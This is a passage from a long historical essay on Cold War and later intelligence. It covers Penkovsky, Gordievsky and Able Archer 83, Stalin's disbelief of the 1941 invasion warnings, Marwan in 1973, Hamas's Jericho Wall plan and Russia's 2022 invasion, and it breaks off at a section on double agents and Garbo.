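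Kennedy's choice depended largely on how soon the missiles could be fired. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told him on 16 October that any air strike had to come before the first missiles were operational. If crews could have fired within hours, Kennedy would have had to attack almost at once or rule out an air strike. *The Cuban Missile* describes how intelligence persuaded him that he did not need to bomb the sites immediately and had a short time for diplomacy. By 20 October his advisers had agreed on a naval blockade, which they called a quarantine.

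Some writers give Penkovsky enormous credit for this. A 1992 book based on transcripts of his meetings with his handlers concludes that no spy in history had supplied more useful material or had greater impact, according to Publishers Weekly's review, *The Spy Who Saved the World*. Benjamin Fischer, the former CIA historian who also doubts Tolkachev, says in SPYSCAPE's *Cuban Missile Crisis* that Penkovsky knew nothing of Khrushchev's plans and was in no position to know. Fischer is very probably right about the plans, since so few people knew of them, but a missile manual is just as useful whether or not the person who copied it knew where the missile was going.

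A better reason for caution is that the Americans had other sources. The interrogators at Opa-locka already had photographs of the SS-4 to show their witness, and Western observers had photographed Soviet missiles on parade in Moscow. Analysts could also follow work at the sites after 16 October, when Kennedy lifted all restrictions on U-2 flights. Len Scott, a British historian who examined the British and American records for *Oleg Penkovsky, British Intelligence and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2011), thinks the case shows how difficult it is to rely on a single source.

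Without Penkovsky's papers, Kennedy would still have known from the photographs that Cuba had ballistic missiles that could hit the United States, and he would almost certainly still have demanded their removal. He would have learned nothing about Cuba from the papers alone. The manuals probably made his advisers more confident in the first week that they had time to think. The case that the manuals prevented an attack later on is weaker, because all 24 medium-range launchers became operational before Khrushchev gave way on 28 October, and Kennedy still did not attack.

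### What the Americans missed

Kennedy repeatedly asked where the nuclear warheads were, and the CIA could never give him a definite answer. *The Photographs That Prevented World War III*, in Smithsonian Magazine, explains that photo interpreters eventually settled on a guarded facility near the port of Mariel. It concludes, from a later study of the original film and interviews with former Soviet officers, that they had picked the wrong place. A warhead is much easier to hide than a 65-foot trailer, and even a good photograph of a storage building doesn't show what is inside.

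The Americans also greatly underestimated the number of Soviet troops. On 17 September the CIA estimated that about 4,200 military technicians had arrived since mid-July or were about to. Citizendium's *Cuban Missile Crisis* gives the total number of troops Khrushchev sent as 42,000. Some of them arrived after 17 September, so the CIA's count was off by less than a factor of ten, but its method was bound to give too low a figure because analysts had counted the voyages of passenger ships. Earlier that month they had recognised that more men might be coming on cargo ships, but they had no way of seeing below deck.

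The most dangerous thing the photo interpreters missed was a stock of nuclear warheads for short-range weapons. They found launchers for FROGs, battlefield rockets that could have hit an American landing force. But the same launchers could fire conventional warheads, so the interpreters could not tell that the Soviets had brought nuclear warheads for these rockets and for short-range cruise missiles. American officials learned of these warheads only in 1992.

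On 16 October General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had talked of a surprise air strike and a blockade, followed by an invasion, though he had little enthusiasm for invading. Neither he nor the other advisers considering an invasion knew that the Soviet troops on the island had nuclear weapons they could use against the landing beaches.

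## Gordievsky's reports and the Soviet war scare of 1983

In 1983 American satellites could photograph Soviet missile bases but could not show whether Soviet leaders expected the United States to attack them. Soviet doctrine favoured striking first once a NATO nuclear attack seemed imminent, so a mistaken fear of attack could have started a war. American officials found such a fear hard to believe because they knew the United States was not planning an attack. The best-known source to report this fear was Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for MI6.

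Some of the Soviet fear came from an overestimate of the range of the Pershing II missile, which the United States was due to start deploying in West Germany late in 1983. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1990), in *The Soviet "War Scare"*, gives the range as 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow. Warsaw Pact sources put it at 2,500 kilometres, and the Soviets calculated that the missiles would cut Moscow's warning of an attack to about eight minutes. A spy who obtained the true design might have eased this worry, if Soviet leaders had believed him.

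### The KGB's search for signs of attack

In May 1981 Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and KGB head Yuri Andropov told a conference of senior KGB officers that the United States was actively preparing for nuclear war. They announced Operation RYAN, named after the Russian initials for a nuclear missile attack. According to *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, the KGB sent its London station instructions in February 1983 for seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks. Officers were to find out where British leaders might shelter, check the stocks held by blood banks, and watch the heads of churches and banks. A later catalogue listed 292 signs, including activity in the White House car park and the mass slaughter of livestock.

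The KGB would have preferred an agent who could report the decision to attack, or a document recording it. Neither it nor the Stasi, the East German security service, had such a source, so they looked for visible preparations, such as the slaughter of cattle. But about a third of American strategic forces were permanently on alert, and Washington could have launched them without these preparations. Benjamin Fischer, the former CIA historian, suggests that the KGB's researchers had fallen back on the lessons of the German invasion in 1941.

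A list this long is bound to produce false alarms. If each of the 292 signs independently had a 1 per cent chance of appearing in an ordinary month, officers would see about three a month, and only about one month in twenty would pass without any.

Gordievsky said that stations had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. The reports then alarmed headquarters, which asked for more. Such reports were about as likely to arrive whether or not an attack was coming, so they were weak evidence of one. According to a 1989 memorandum printed in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the London station ignored the instructions until it realised that Moscow was serious. In the summer of 1983 it sent some reports that Gordievsky later thought might have fed the fear.

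### The computer model

The KGB also used a computer model to judge the danger. According to the Advisory Board, the model had been running since 1979 and weighed 40,000 items of military, political and economic data. About 200 employees kept it up to date. They reportedly chose factors the Soviets thought had been decisive in the Second World War. The United States had a fixed score of 100. The model's designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, and preferably at 70, but dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

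Even a perfect measure of relative strength could not have shown whether the United States meant to attack. The KGB's analysts linked strength to intent by assuming that decisive superiority might tempt the Americans to strike. They had reason to doubt this, because the United States had not attacked in 1961, when the Soviet Union had four launchers for intercontinental missiles and was far weaker than in 1984. Another 40,000 items would not have helped much, because the KGB most needed to know what President Reagan intended, and it had no source who knew.

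It is unclear how much attention Soviet leaders paid to the model. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, reportedly received its results every month. The board suspected that the leaders, nearly all trained as engineers, found the numbers persuasive, but it had no evidence that they based war plans on them. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles uses East German and Czechoslovak archives to argue that RYAN was still a research project in 1983. That October, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that the central decisions about it had not yet been made. Both accounts could be right if the KGB was already calculating relative strength while still designing a system to process the warning signs.

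In private, Soviet leaders sounded less alarmed than the telegrams to KGB stations suggested. In 1981 Andropov told the head of the Stasi that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war", and added that he might be wrong. In May 1983 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Politburo that he did not think the Americans would dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason. These remarks are better evidence of what the leaders believed than any list of signs, though they predate the most tense weeks of 1983.

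### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staffs rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an annual exercise called Able Archer. In the scenario, Soviet forces had invaded West Germany and used chemical weapons. According to a British report printed by the National Security Archive, NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats that year. Messages sent before the exercise also moved forces, on paper, from normal readiness to general alert. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) adds that some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

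On the evening of 2 November, the Soviet air force put its fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany on heightened alert. Each regiment was to arm one squadron and have it ready to take off within 30 minutes, a total of at least 108 aircraft if the order applied to every regiment. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, read about this on 5 November. He advised his commander to watch the situation but not to raise the readiness of American aircraft.

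Perroots learned only in December that Soviet air units in Poland had also gone on alert, and that their measures "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He later wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known at the time.

Gordievsky knew nothing about the air force alert, which the Americans had detected through intercepts. He reported that Moscow had sent KGB stations a telegram on 8 or 9 November, telling them of an alert at American bases that had not taken place. He said the telegram implied that the countdown to a first strike might have begun. No copy has turned up, and Miles says KGB officers then in Washington do not remember it.

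### The British warning and the American estimate

By March 1984 the British were warning Washington that Soviet leaders might really be afraid. Their ambassador raised the matter with Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior official at the State Department. The department's intelligence bureau gave Eagleburger a sceptical account, which its briefer said was meant to "discourage the British". Some Americans suspected the Foreign Office of using the scare to get Reagan to soften his language and delay the new missiles.

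In May the American intelligence agencies issued a formal estimate in which they strongly believed that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict", and described the talk of war mainly as propaganda. Their chief evidence was that the Soviets had not put their forces as a whole on alert.

The Advisory Board, a panel that advises the president on intelligence, reviewed the estimate in 1990 after more than 75 interviews. It pointed out that the Soviets had not held a force-wide alert since the Second World War, so the absence of one was weak evidence of calm. Some analysts had also assumed that units they had no information about were at normal readiness. The estimate stated its main conclusion categorically, despite including a caveat that analysts knew too little about the Soviet leadership's state of mind.

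The board wanted analysts to set out each plausible explanation, its probability and the risk of wrongly rejecting it. Under this approach, even a 10 per cent chance that the fear was real would have justified giving Moscow more notice of nuclear exercises, because doing so has few drawbacks.

In June William Casey, the director of the CIA, sent Reagan a different view, written by his warning staff. It listed measures that had required considerable sacrifice from the Soviets, such as withholding army help from the harvest and converting tractor factories to make tanks. Casey argued that governments do not usually sacrifice so much for a bluff. Reagan called the events "really scary".

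### What Gordievsky changed in London and Washington

Margaret Thatcher received Gordievsky's reports while he was still in London. In September 1983 she decided on more contact with the Soviet bloc, and she began to seek better relations with Moscow, attending Andropov's funeral in February 1984 and receiving Mikhail Gorbachev that December. Able Archer can't have started this change, because her decision came before the exercise, but Gordievsky's earlier reports may have encouraged it.

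Washington received some of Gordievsky's information from the British, but Miles says they shared it systematically only after Gordievsky defected. In 1985 the KGB began to suspect him, perhaps because of Aldrich Ames, and questioned him in Moscow. MI6 smuggled him out that July. In October American officials circulated a fuller report based on his debriefing and on documents from KGB headquarters. Reagan held his first summit with Gorbachev the next month.

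Gordievsky's admirers credit him with turning Reagan towards better relations with Moscow. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's former national security adviser, rejected this in 1988. He remembered discussing the reports with Reagan, who thought the Soviets were either strangely paranoid or pretending to be afraid, and saw no reason to change course either way. According to McFarlane, Reagan had always meant to build up American strength in his first term and return to diplomacy in his second. A conciliatory speech in January 1984 was part of that plan.

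The National Security Archive says that Reagan's diary contradicts McFarlane. On 18 November 1983 Reagan wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the Americans should tell them nobody intended to do it. The entry shows that he took the fear more seriously than McFarlane recalled. But it doesn't mention Gordievsky, and Reagan was hearing about Soviet anxiety from many sources. Gordievsky probably strengthened a change already under way, and there is little evidence that the change depended on him.

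Gordievsky's documents gave the West good evidence, which Soviet speeches could not, that Soviet alarm was more than propaganda. A government may exaggerate its fears in public to frighten foreign voters, but it has less reason to do so in secret orders to its own intelligence officers. The orders were weaker evidence that Andropov expected an attack. Two American intelligence officials suggested in 1989 that he might have played up the threat to win the army's support for his rise to power. Gordievsky himself never believed in the threat and thought that RYAN might be a political ploy.

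### The dispute over the danger

The Advisory Board concluded that in 1983 the Americans might have inadvertently put relations with Moscow on "a hair trigger". When its report came out in 2015, Jones and colleagues called it the strongest evidence yet that the danger had been real. They cited its findings that the Soviets flew more than 36 intelligence missions during the exercise, moved nuclear weapons to delivery units by helicopter and suspended other flights from 4 to 10 November.

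Miles objects that American evidence cannot establish what Soviet leaders thought. The Politburo met on 15 and 24 November and spent most of its time on domestic affairs. Several senior officers and officials later denied that anyone had expected an attack, and Gorbachev, then a Politburo member, said the exercise had never come to the Politburo's attention. Miles also points to 26 September, when a Soviet satellite system falsely reported American missiles in flight. The duty officer dismissed the alarm and the General Staff accepted his judgement at once, which commanders expecting a surprise attack might not have done.

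He adds that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached the simulated use of nuclear weapons. This argument is weaker, because according to the board the suspension of flying lasted until the 10th. The denials are not conclusive either, because former commanders had reason to present themselves as level-headed, and most of the relevant Soviet files remain closed. But it is hard to believe that the Politburo would have ignored the exercise if its members had thought it was cover for an attack.

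State Department historians made Perroots's account public in February 2021. Miles did not change his mind, and published *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* the next month (Miles, 2021). In 2025 the department removed the 15 pages from its official history, and the National Security Archive republished them that November. The Archive also highlighted a February 1984 article in the Soviet General Staff's journal, which described NATO's latest exercises as difficult to distinguish from preparations for a real attack. This is Soviet evidence that officers worried about exercises, though they may also have been arguing for higher readiness.

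The newer documents make the air force alert look more serious without showing that any Soviet leader considered striking first. The clearest danger was that each side might have responded to the other's precautions. If Perroots had recommended an alert, Soviet officers would have seen real American aircraft preparing for war during an exercise they already distrusted.

### Rainer Rupp's reports from NATO

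The Warsaw Pact had its own source on NATO's intentions. Rainer Rupp, a West German whom the Stasi called Topas, had worked at NATO headquarters in Brussels since 1977 and photographed about 10,000 pages of secret documents. For urgent messages he used a device disguised as a calculator, which turned coded text into a short burst of static that he could send from a telephone box. In November 1983 he reported no sign that NATO was preparing to attack.

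The Berliner's *Cooling the Cold War*, an interview with Rupp, says that the Soviets called off their offensive after his message reassured them. No known Soviet order or record supports this, and Rupp says he has never claimed to have prevented a war. If Miles is right, Soviet leaders were not planning an offensive for Rupp to stop. They also had another way to check for an attack, because Soviet officers monitored the circuits NATO would use to release nuclear weapons and believed they would recognise a real order.

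Rupp was well placed to notice NATO preparations, but the United States could have launched its own missiles without telling his office. Good access also didn't guarantee that his readers would draw the right conclusion. According to the Wilson Center's *East German Spying Reveals NATO War Plans*, Stasi spies obtained NATO's essentially defensive plans, but East German and Soviet leaders took them as cover for a first strike.

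Milton Bearden, who ran the CIA's operations against the Eastern bloc, said secret services on both sides had helped keep the Cold War from becoming open war. Rupp may have helped reassure East German officers, who wrote before the exercise that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. Gordievsky's warnings probably made some Western officials more careful from 1984 on, but Perroots had not seen those warnings when he advised against an American alert.

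## True warnings that were not believed

On 16 June 1941 a German air force officer in Berlin sent word to Moscow that Hitler was about to attack the Soviet Union. The next day Stalin summoned Pavel Fitin, the head of Soviet foreign intelligence, and asked what kind of man the source was. In *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (2015), a memoir he wrote in 1970, Fitin recalls describing a German who worked in the Air Ministry, sympathised with the Soviet cause and was very well informed. After a long pause Stalin said, "Disinformation! You are free to go." German armies crossed the border five days later.

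The officer was Harro Schulze-Boysen, who processed reports from German air attachés abroad. He and Arvid Harnack, an official at the economics ministry, led a circle of Germans who opposed the Nazis, and a Soviet intelligence officer had been in touch with Schulze-Boysen since March. On 2 April he reported that the invasion plans were complete, but on 17 April that the Germans were still undecided. Fitin remembered the message of 16 June as giving 22 June as the invasion date. The website Weapons and Warfare lists a report from that day that gave 22 to 25 June, so Fitin may have remembered the warning as more exact than it was.

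Moscow had another good source in Richard Sorge, a GRU officer in Tokyo who posed as a Nazi journalist and had become a confidant of the German ambassador, Eugen Ott. According to *Richard Sorge* (Oleson, 2024), he reported on 30 May that Berlin had told Ott to expect the invasion in the second half of June, and that Ott was 95 per cent certain of war. GRU officials had marked one of his earlier warnings "doubtful material". They may have had some excuse, because Sorge's radio operator had lost his enthusiasm for spying and was sending shortened, inaccurate versions of the reports. Stalin dismissed Sorge as "a little shit" who had set himself up with factories and brothels in Japan, according to The New York Review of Books.

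### Stalin's reasons and the German cover stories

*What Stalin Knew* (Steury 2006), a review of a book by the retired CIA officer David Murphy, cites a count of 87 credible warnings that Stalin received in 1940 and 1941. The historian Kirill Anderson points out in *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion* that they gave different dates for the German attack. By 21 June at least fourteen specific dates had passed without an attack, and Stalin saw only that the predictions kept failing. Some of the spies who got the date wrong may have been right when they reported it, because Hitler had first wanted his army ready by 15 May and settled on 22 June only at the end of April.

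Stalin was also sure that Hitler would finish with Britain before turning east, because Germany had lost the First World War fighting on two fronts. Haslam (2000), in *Stalin and the German invasion of Russia 1941*, summarises the historian Gabriel Gorodetsky's finding that Stalin relied on this deduction rather than on his agents' reports. Stalin also reasoned that Germany would not risk the supplies it was getting from him, and that Britain wanted to drag him into the war. He was right that Germany needed the supplies and that Britain wanted the Soviet Union in the war, but he could not infer Hitler's decision from either fact.

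The Germans could not hide three million men, so they spread false explanations for the troops' presence. Murphy prints two letters in which Hitler assured Stalin that the troops had moved east to escape British bombing and to disguise preparations for invading England, although some historians may doubt that the letters are genuine. According to rumours, the troops were heading for British positions in the Middle East. Stalin's biographer Stephen Kotkin told the Hoover Institution that the story that won Stalin over was that Hitler meant to use the army for blackmail and would soon demand something like Ukraine. German officials repeated such stories where they expected Soviet spies to hear them. Stalin therefore received excellent reports mixed with falsehoods. He recognised some of the falsehoods, and dismissed the accurate reports along with them.

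Many British officials also expected a German ultimatum, and some still did after codebreakers had given them actual German war orders, so Stalin did not have to be unusually paranoid to believe in one. He could not tell from troop counts whether an attack or a blackmail demand was coming, because one would expect Germany to mass an army before either.

Stalin could have inferred more from the absence of an ultimatum, without any further help from spies. A blackmailer has to deliver his demands, and by mid-June the Germans were avoiding every chance to do so. They put off a proposed visit by the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. On 21 June, when the Soviet ambassador urgently sought a meeting, the German foreign minister had deliberately left Berlin. Suppose Stalin had thought blackmail three times as likely as attack. Suppose also that a blackmailer, with his army ready and the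 summer passing, had only a 20 per cent chance of still being silent at that date, while an attacker would almost certainly be silent. The silence should then have raised Stalin's estimate of the probability of attack from 25 per cent to about 63 per cent.

Scholars disagree about whether Stalin's character was to blame. The historian Geoffrey Roberts argues that Stalin had a political rationale, that the intelligence was ambiguous and that other Soviet decision-makers shared his view. Bar-Joseph (2018), in *Response to Geoffrey Roberts, Stalin, Trump, and the Politics of Narcissism*, replies that Georgy Zhukov, the chief of the General Staff, and Semyon Timoshenko, the defence commissar, also wanted to put off war until 1942 but thought it highly likely in 1941. He adds that fear of British deception cannot explain why Stalin forbade his forces to shoot down German aircraft photographing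 Soviet territory. Bar-Joseph makes a good case that a reasonable person could have read the signs correctly, though generals are usually quicker than politicians to expect an attack.

Fear also spoiled the reports before Stalin read them. Filipp Golikov, who ran the GRU, admitted in 1965 that he had distorted intelligence to please Stalin because he was afraid of him. On the eve of the invasion he reported about 120 German divisions in the east and slightly more against Britain, which fitted Stalin's theory. At least 154 actually faced the Soviet Union. Golikov's predecessor, Ivan Proskurov, had insisted on telling Stalin the truth, and Stalin's executioners shot him in October 1941.

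Late on 21 June Stalin allowed his commanders to raise the readiness of troops on the border, as long as they provoked nobody. If he had believed Schulze-Boysen's warning on the 17th, he would have had several days to disperse aircraft and man the defences, and German pilots would have destroyed fewer planes on the ground. The Red Army would probably still have suffered terrible defeats, because it was halfway through a reorganisation and Stalin had killed or imprisoned many of its best officers.

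### Sorge's reports on Japan

Moscow paid Sorge more attention after the invasion. It most wanted to learn from him whether Japan would attack Siberia while the Red Army was losing in the west. Sorge's best source was Hotsumi Ozaki, an adviser to the Japanese prime minister. Ozaki learned that a conference held in the emperor's presence on 2 July had decided to advance south, against the British, Dutch and Americans. On 12 July Sorge reported that Japan would certainly join the war if the Red Army suffered defeat, and would otherwise stay neutral. Stalin initialled this telegram. The report was accurate, but the answer could not yet be fully known because Japan's choice depended on battles still to be fought. On 23 August Sorge added that many Japanese soldiers were receiving short trousers, which were unsuitable for Siberia.

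Nigel Askey, a historian who traced every division, calls it largely a myth that Sorge's reports saved Moscow by letting Stalin bring fresh divisions from the east. Many historians have credited the reports with this, and according to one account that Oleson quotes, Stalin moved over half the available troops in Siberia. Askey counts 28 divisions that moved west from the Urals, Siberia, Central Asia and the Far East in the second half of 1941. Half of them had gone by the end of July, most under orders given before the German attack. Only the 14 that moved from August onwards could have been sent because of Sorge's reports, and only eight of those joined armies that might have helped to defend Moscow. In the same six months the Soviet Union raised 182 new rifle divisions.

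Askey's count would miss men and tanks that travelled separately, and he dates Sorge's information later than the telegrams suggest. Even so, the numbers are consistent with only a modest effect from Sorge's reports. Stalin had to move some troops from the east when the Germans neared Moscow, whatever Japan intended. The reports probably made that decision easier and perhaps earlier. The Japanese police arrested Sorge on 18 October. The GRU's files on how Moscow used his work remain closed.

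### The Israeli concept and the warnings of 1973

In 1973 Israeli military intelligence relied on a theory that its officers called "the concept". It held that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. The belief about Egypt was based largely on Egyptian secrets. Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the late President Nasser and a close aide to his successor, Anwar Sadat, had been giving documents to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, since about 1970. The documents showed that Egyptian leaders did think this way. But in late 1972 Sadat decided to fight a limited war without the long-range weapons. His army would cross the Suez Canal and stay under the cover of its anti-aircraft missiles. Israeli analysts kept relying on the concept after this decision had made it outdated.

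On 25 September 1973 King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to Israel and told Golda Meir, the prime minister, that the Syrian army had moved into position to attack. Meir asked whether Syria would fight without Egypt, and he replied that he thought the two would cooperate. Israeli analysts already knew about the Syrian deployment but attributed it to fear of Israel, whose pilots had shot down a dozen Syrian aircraft that month. They took the Egyptian build-up along the Suez Canal for an annual exercise. Soviet families began flying out of Egypt and Syria on 4 October, which was harder to explain, but Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, still considered war unlikely the next day.

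In the spring, Marwan and others had warned of war in May. Zeira disagreed, and the army made expensive preparations against his advice. No war came, so his judgement carried more weight by the autumn, although being right about May did not show that Sadat would not attack later.

Marwan then asked for an urgent meeting with the Mossad's chief, Zvi Zamir, according to Ynetnews' *Tales of an angel*, which draws on a book of documents the Mossad published in 2023. They met in London late on 5 October. Marwan put the chance of war the next day at 99 per cent, according to Middle East Eye's *Israel*, a report on the same documents. Zamir's message reached Israel before dawn. Meir refused to launch a pre-emptive air strike, but that morning she approved calling up more than 100,000 reservists. Marwan had said the attack would come around sunset, but it began at about two in the afternoon.

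The reservists thus had a head start of perhaps four or five hours. This did little for the few hundred soldiers in the forts along the canal, which the Egyptians crossed that afternoon. It mattered far more on the Golan Heights, where Syrian tanks nearly broke through the next day and the first reserve units arrived just in time to help stop them. A review published by the CIA endorses the conclusion of Uri Bar-Joseph's book on Marwan that Marwan's intelligence saved Israel from being overrun on two fronts. That is a strong claim for a few hours' warning, but it is plausible on the Golan, where the warning was probably decisive. It would have helped much more had Meir's advisers acted on the deployments a few days earlier.

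### Whether Marwan was a double agent

An official inquiry blamed Zeira for the failure, and he lost his post. He later argued that Marwan had been working for Egypt, which Brookings describes as an attempt to clear Zeira's department. *The intelligence chief who went fishing in the cold* examines the dispute between Zeira and Zamir over whether Zeira had leaked Marwan's identity to journalists. The dispute went to arbitration, and in 2007 the arbitrator ruled that he had. Marwan fell to his death from the balcony of his London flat that summer, and the police never established whether he jumped or was pushed.

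People without Zeira's motive have made the same accusation. Bregman, a historian who had publicly exposed Marwan and was due to meet him around the time he died, calls him the jewel in the crown of Egypt's deception plan. In 2025 the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth published an investigation by the journalist Ronen Bergman, based on unpublished intelligence files. According to Ynetnews' summary, *Egypt praises 1973 Yom Kippur war spy after Israeli report*, Marwan attended meetings from late August 1973 at which the Egyptian and Syrian presidents settled how to fight and chose 6 October. He did not pass this on, but gave his handlers other dates and suggested that war might not come at all. The investigation also quoted Shlomo Gazit, who rebuilt military intelligence after the war and thought Marwan was the central cog in the deception. Gazit had allowed his remarks to appear only after his death.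 According to an article from the Israeli institute ICGS, Yaakov Rosenfeld, who headed the military desk in the Egyptian branch in 1973, also reported signs that Marwan was a double agent.

The Mossad called the findings baseless. In *A Question of Loyalty*, Bar-Joseph had already examined the arguments for the double-agent theory and found them groundless.

If Bergman's files are accurate, Marwan's silence in September is the hardest fact for his defenders to explain. But very few Egyptians knew the date, and a spy who gave it away weeks ahead would have been an obvious suspect. He may also have wanted Israel's money without wanting Egypt to lose. But a controlled agent had little reason to bring the head of the Mossad to London on the eve of the attack. Egypt could have protected his reputation with a warning an hour beforehand, or a plausible excuse afterwards, without giving Israel time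 to send reservists and extra tanks against the Syrians on the Golan. Marwan seems more likely to have been a genuine source who held things back than an agent Egypt controlled throughout, though the 2025 files make the second possibility harder to dismiss.

### Hamas's attack plan

Fifty years and a day after that attack, on 7 October 2023, Hamas broke out of Gaza, killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Michigan Public (2025) reports that an inquiry by the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, found that the agency had known of a Hamas battle plan as early as 2018 but had not thought it realistic. Accounts differ on when Israel obtained the plan, partly because there were two documents. The Jerusalem Post describes a raid plan found in 2018 and a fuller one from 2022, which the Israelis called "Jericho Wall". Jericho Wall described a surprise attack on the army division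 around Gaza and the taking of hostages.

A sergeant in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, took the plan seriously. In an email that IDA reprints, the sergeant told senior intelligence officers that Hamas had trained forces for the attack and that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". This inference was sound, because an organisation will practise at length only a few of the plans it writes. The superiors who disagreed believed that Hamas was unable to carry out the attack and, for the moment, did not want to. Hamas encouraged this belief by publicly seeking a ceasefire while it prepared, according to Ynetnews' *How Hamas outsmarted Israel*.

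Other people who needed the plan never got it. Ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan* reports, from a classified inquiry, that nobody briefed Shlomi Binder, who headed the army's Operations Division, on Jericho Wall. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, had earlier run both military intelligence and the southern command, but he first heard of it two weeks into the war, according to Ynetnews.

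The Jericho Wall plan contained no date. Hamas meant to attack during the Jewish holidays of autumn 2022, then at Passover in 2023, but postponed both times. If a source had reported either date, Israel might have sent troops to the border and seen nothing happen, much as in May 1973. Officers did get some warning on the last night. Binder heard of unusual activity in Gaza at 2:30 a.m., and half an hour later the head of the southern command explained it away, using assumptions he had himself warned against. The attack began at 6:29, according to the army's timeline in JNS. Four hours was too little time to mobilise the reserves, but commanders could have woken the garrisons and put helicopters in the air. An officer who had the plan in mind would have had a much better reason to do so.

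Israeli investigators are still working out why the plan had so little effect. According to Fabian's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF’s handling of intel*, Halevi's successor, Eyal Zamir, appointed a retired general, Roni Numa, to head a panel on the subject. The panel can examine only the military, not the political leadership, according to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, so its findings will not settle what ministers knew.

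### Russia's invasion plan in 2022

In the winter of 2021–22 several governments saw much the same evidence about Russia and disagreed about what it meant. Russia did little to hide the forces it was gathering around Ukraine, but President Putin's intentions were harder to discover. Former intelligence officials told The Intercept (2022) that they doubted Washington could listen to Putin himself and thought it more likely that the Americans had intercepted other officials. An invasion of that size requires many people to receive orders and pass them on, so even one man's decision can soon be intercepted in many places.

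American and British officials concluded that Putin would invade Ukraine, and they published much of their intelligence, including maps of the expected route, Russian troop numbers and possible dates (Euronews, 2022). Neither French military intelligence nor Ukraine's government was persuaded. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that his analysts had thought the cost of conquering Ukraine would be monstrous and that Russia had other options.

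French analysts correctly judged that Russia would suffer heavy losses if it invaded Ukraine, but they wrongly assumed that Putin had made the same calculation. Sherman Kent's office had made a very similar assumption about Khrushchev and Cuba in 1962. The Americans correctly predicted the invasion, though they expected Kyiv to fall within days. American and British warnings were also less credible after Iraq, where both governments had been confident and wrong. A French analyst in January 2022 could reasonably discount a conclusion from Washington, but should then have studied the underlying intercepts more closely instead of relying on what a sensible Russian leader would do.

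Volodymyr Zelensky had other reasons to play down the danger of a Russian invasion. A general mobilisation might have caused panic, wrecked the economy and given Moscow a pretext, which Stalin had also feared giving Hitler. A leader can suspect that a warning is true and still judge that acting on it openly would make things worse, so public calm is poor evidence of what he believes.

### Noise and inevitability

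Roberta Wohlstetter, an American historian, gave the classic explanation of such failures in *Pearl Harbor* (1962). American officials in 1941 had plenty of signs that Japan would attack, but they also had signs pointing to Siberia, South-East Asia and local sabotage. She called the first kind signals and the rest noise. Signals are hard to pick out until the attack has come.

Her account fits the fourteen wrong dates Stalin received better than it fits the later cases. In 1973 the Israelis could see two armies massed on their borders, and in 2022 anyone could read the American warnings in a newspaper. Jericho Wall was about as clear as a signal can be. In these cases people went wrong mostly because they had a theory that explained the evidence and did not ask how well the rival theory explained it. Clearing away irrelevant reports would not have fixed this. In Israel in 2023 it might have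 made things worse, because officers who thought the plan unrealistic would have discarded the sergeant's email first.

Richard Betts, an American political scientist, argued in a 1978 article that intelligence failures are inevitable. The evidence before an attack is usually ambiguous, leaders make the final decision, and each reform brings a new weakness. If analysts sound the alarm more readily, for example, they will raise more false alarms, and people will stop listening. Suppose a government faces 100 threatening build-ups, ten of which lead to war. Analysts who predict nine of the ten wars and raise a false alarm in 20 per cent of the other cases will sound 27 alarms, 18 of them false. If they demand stronger evidence, they might cut the false alarms to four or five but predict only six of the wars. Better analysts can reduce both kinds of error at once, but they are unlikely to eliminate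 either.

Betts is convincing about the long run, but that doesn't mean any particular failure was unavoidable. In each of these cases somebody with similar evidence got it right: Timoshenko and Zhukov, the sergeant, and the Americans and British in 2022. Some of them may have been lucky, and people tend to forget the officers who warned of attacks that never came, but those who got it right had good reasons at the time.

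With the same reports, a better reasoner in Stalin's place would have noticed that no ultimatum had come. One in Zeira's place would have asked how old the evidence for the concept was and whether Sadat had said anything since, and would have separated the odds of war from the decision to prepare. If being caught without the reserves would do fifty times as much harm as calling them up, a call-up is worthwhile whenever the chance of war exceeds 2 per cent, and "unlikely" usually means more than that. Egypt often held exercises, so this rule would have led to many unnecessary call-ups. Smaller steps, such as moving a tank brigade forward, would have been worth taking at even lower odds.

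Better reasoning would have helped less in predicting the dates. Nobody could have worked out 22 June from German troop counts, or 7 October from a plan that named no day. Better reasoning also could not have helped Binder and Halevi judge a document that their own intelligence service had not shown them.

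## Double agents and deliberate deception

Stalin was wrong to call Schulze-Boysen's warning disinformation, but he was right that a spy's reports might come from the enemy. To deceive an opponent through a double agent, an intelligence service first has to make the opponent trust the agent by supplying true reports. Intelligence officers call this material feed, and they choose facts that do little harm or will arrive too late to use. The service also needs feedback on whether the opponent believes the reports and what he does about them. It can then save its false report for when he has to make an important decision.

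### Garbo and the Normandy landings

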